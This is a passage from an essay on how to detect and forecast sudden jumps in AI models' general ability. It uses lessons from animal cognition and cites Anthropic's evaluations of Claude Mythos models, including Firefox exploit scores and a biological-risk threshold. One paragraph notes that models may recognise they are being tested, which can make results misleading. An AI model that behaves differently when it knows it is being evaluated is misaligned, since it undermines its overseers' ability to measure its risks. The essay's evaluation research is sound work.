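If one constraint, such as limited working memory capacity, holds back many abilities, easing it should improve all of them at once, as in the capacity theory of human intelligence.

The pattern of an AI model's gains is better evidence of a jump in generality than a general rise in scores, because a new model usually beats an old one at nearly everything. Suppose a model can hold three items in memory, and researchers give it problems in law, chemistry and map reading that require holding two, four or six items. If its memory grows to four items, its scores should rise on the four-item problems in all three subjects and stay about the same on the rest. Developers could test this by varying how much information one model can use at once, without retraining it.

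The test itself might cause a false alarm. If a developer raises the limit on answer length, scores may go up in every subject just because the older version ran out of room before finishing its answers.

### New tasks learned from fewer examples

Children learned the oddity task in far fewer trials than monkeys, so speed of learning separates species that differ in general ability. Researchers can count the examples an AI model needs to reach, say, 80 per cent accuracy on tasks invented after its training ended. A sharp drop in that number across many unrelated tasks would be a warning sign.

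The tasks have to be new to the model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes a similar point, that anyone who claims an ability is emergent assumes that it is general, that simpler models lack it, and that the model isn't relying on memorised answers or other shortcuts. For this reason, Anthropic used unpublished genetic sequences in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the model's system card (a report on abilities and risks) of September 2026.

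The same document contains a possible false alarm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models in a contest based on AI research. But METR thought the model's training might have been optimised specifically for similar tasks, and Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on the tests that needed the most judgement.

### Skills combined without prompting

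Great tits combined two separately learned steps to open a puzzle box. Researchers can look for the same ability in AI by teaching a model two invented skills, such as a code and a board game, and then giving it a problem that requires both skills but doesn't mention them.

Multiplying the separate scores gives the expected combined score, provided that errors are independent and combining the skills adds no difficulty. A model that uses the code correctly 90 per cent of the time and plays the right move 80 per cent of the time should then solve 72 per cent of the combined problems. If it solves only 20 per cent, it has trouble combining the skills. If its successor solves 70 per cent but is no better at either skill alone, it has become better at combining them. Twenty skills form 190 possible pairs, so one such improvement could affect many tasks.

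Improvement in two separate skills can look like improvement in combining them. If a model's reliability on each skill rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its expected score on problems that require both rises from 25 to 81 per cent, even though it is no better at combining them.

### Steeper gains from training

If new brain architectures bring benefits only after a delay, a new AI design might score no better than the old one at first but gain more from further training. Suppose the old and new designs both fail 40 per cent of problems, and each doubling of training cuts the old design's failures by a tenth and the new design's by a fifth. After one doubling, the old design fails 36 per cent and the new one 32 per cent, a difference that is easy to mistake for noise. After five, the old design fails 24 per cent and the new one 13 per cent.

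Developers can measure whether a new design improves faster with scale than an old one by training both at several small scales and comparing the slopes. The comparison is misleading if they tuned the new design more carefully than the old one, or if its advantage disappears at larger scales. Outsiders mostly have to plot scores against release dates, where a single large improvement can look like the start of a steeper trend.

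That happened in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. By September, Anthropic had several newer models to compare. They were above the old trend line by a similar margin but improving at the old rate, so the company concluded that the leap was a one-time shift. One or two models could not have settled this. On the company's index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, but the uncertainty range for Mythos 5.1 alone ran from 158 to 169. (Some of that uncertainty is probably common to both models, so the comparison between them is a little more precise than this suggests.)

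### Discoveries that accumulate

AI systems that kept and extended one another's discoveries might accumulate knowledge as people did, even if no single system had become more capable.

Anthropic has tested one step of this process. It gave models eight graded reports of earlier attempts at modelling and designing RNA sequences and asked them to do better. Mythos 5.1 scored higher on every measure with the reports than without them, whereas earlier models had improved on all but one measure. However, the models had 24 hours and two million tokens (small chunks of text) with the reports, and only two hours and one million tokens without them. The extra time could explain some or all of the gain. Models can also score higher by copying. If the scores of the eight attempts followed a bell curve, a model that resubmitted the best one would beat the average attempt by about 1.4 standard deviations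 without discovering anything.

A stronger test would run a chain of systems for many rounds, with each system inheriting only what the previous one wrote down. A comparison system would work alone for the same total time. The chain would show real accumulation if it kept improving after the lone system had stalled. The early gains would be a false alarm if the chain improved for two rounds and then levelled off.

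### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Partial-credit scoring can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score hides. In a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, a model tries to exploit known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser. It gets half credit for an important intermediate step and full credit for a working exploit. The table gives Anthropic's reported results.

| Model | Full credit | At least half credit |
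|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 98.0% or more |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are 36 points apart on full credit but only 3 on half credit. A forecaster who had seen only Opus 5's results would have known that the first stage was nearly solved, but not how soon a model would master the second. Partial credit also doesn't smooth out every jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models on the probability they gave to the right answer and still found abrupt improvement on two benchmarks.

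Forecasters can also measure component skills and use them to calculate how often a model will complete a whole task, but small errors in the measurements produce large errors in the result. In the 20-step task, if reliability per step is estimated at 95 per cent but could be two points higher or lower, the completion rate could be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent. The calculation also fails if the task needs a skill that nobody measured.

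Snell and colleagues tried a third method, fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on different numbers of examples. Before fine-tuning, these copies did little or no better than chance on the task. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still rise above chance.

Snell and colleagues described performance with the formula A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's loss, or its error in predicting text. Performance stays at a floor, B, until the loss drops below E, and then rises with slope A as the loss falls further. E depends on the number of examples, D, as E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the data. They extrapolated this curve to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should start to manage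 the task without fine-tuning, and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the method worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 4.3 times the computing power |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

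If each new model uses four times as much computing power as the last, the method gives about one model's warning on the first two benchmarks and less on the others. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a thousandfold increase in computing power on tasks where small models already did better than chance.

The method predicts one ability at a time, and someone has to choose the task. Researchers could still use it to help forecast generality by running it on dozens of unrelated tasks. If the predicted starting points were spread widely, general ability would probably grow in small steps. If many of them fell close together, a jump might be near. Snell and colleagues warn, however, that fine-tuning may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, which is the most important case for generality.

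The fourth method extrapolates across model families. Companies differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power, but the relation between simple and complex skills may be similar across their models. If so, forecasters can use many companies' models to predict how a future model will do on a hard task. This gives them more data, but the models are so alike that they add little independent evidence. A new design could also break the relation, which would make the method unreliable when a warning is most needed.

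### How the forecasts have held up

The public record for 2025 and 2026 is sparse. Snell and colleagues mainly tested their predictions on abilities that larger models had already shown, so they could check them against known answers. They also made one real forecast, that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, so nobody has been able to check this forecast.

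The study of induction heads did better because it fixed its criteria in advance and passed a blind test of whether its method transferred to new cases. But an induction head is one well-understood mechanism, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for general ability.

Simple trend lines missed the two most abrupt changes in the recent record. The trend across Anthropic's earlier models did not predict Mythos Preview's leap. A straight line through the AI forecasting team's four scores from 2024 and 2025 would have put the team about 30 points behind the professionals in spring 2026, when it had almost caught up. Four noisy scores are a weak basis for a forecast, but AI developers often have no more data than that on a new kind of test.

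### Lessons from animal tests

Psychologists have had more than a century to learn how tests of unfamiliar minds go wrong. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. They compare the horse with image-recognition networks that identify objects very accurately but fail on pictures altered in ways people can't see, because the networks rely mostly on textures and other superficial features.

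In both cases, the remedy is to work out how a simpler strategy would perform and design a test that strategy would fail, as Fagot's team did with its baboons. An AI that seems to combine two skills should be tested on problems where the usual combination gives the wrong answer.

New variants of a task serve a similar purpose, because a score on one version may not predict the score on another, as with the pheasants. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that applied this principle to AI. Programs could explore a simulated playground but could not practise the animal-cognition tasks in the test. The equivalent for a language model is a set of problems with the same underlying structure but new wording and subject matter. If the model's score falls sharply on these, its apparent gain in generality probably came from familiarity with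 the test.

The opposite mistake is to confuse a system's performance with its ability. Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object that an experimenter had moved. Voudouris and colleagues report that the dogs were following the container instead, and that later tests suggest they do have the ability. Language models have had trouble adding large numbers partly because they process common groups of digits as single units, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem. A developer who made that change would see arithmetic scores rise sharply even though the model's grasp of arithmetic had not changed.

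Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or merely brings out an ability that was already there. If the ability was already there, a better prompt or tool could bring it out suddenly, without new training. Evaluators should therefore give a model good tools, several attempts and plenty of time before they conclude that it can't do something. Results can also be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes.

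### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

All these problems affected a decision Anthropic made when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

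In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results. Teams of people had 16 hours to work on a scientific scenario with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research of little relevance.

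Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold. His objection is about the next model or the one after it. Each new model scores a little higher, and he expects someone will eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses. He writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The Firefox results show why he may be right. When a task needs several abilities, a model with most of them can still fail, then may quickly succeed once it acquires the last. Weaknesses of this kind, including poor strategic judgement and a lack of original ideas, kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools reduced these weaknesses somewhat, so part of a step change could come from how people use a model. But the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. The highest-rated report on Mythos 5.2 came from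 a team of specialists, who could supply judgement that the model lacked, and even their plans were not very feasible. This suggests that more than one ability is missing, or that 16 hours was too short.

The measurements are also too coarse to detect a small step. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored it 0 out of 4. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that the conclusion depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also estimate that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model on one automated test, so the test may have understated what the model could do. They call for more experts, new automated tests and checks by outside organisations.

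Those changes would make the judgement about each model more reliable, but they wouldn't help forecast what later models could do. To forecast that, Anthropic could score each missing ability separately, track it from model to model, and test what happens when experts supply it. If supplying one ability made the plans feasible, there would be little warning left before a model could produce feasible plans without help.

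The company could also publish the score that would meet its threshold, as Mowshowitz asks. For automated AI research, it has set the threshold at a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. METR estimates that AI has already sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, so Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. For biology, outsiders have no comparable figure, so they can't tell how far a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is from the threshold.
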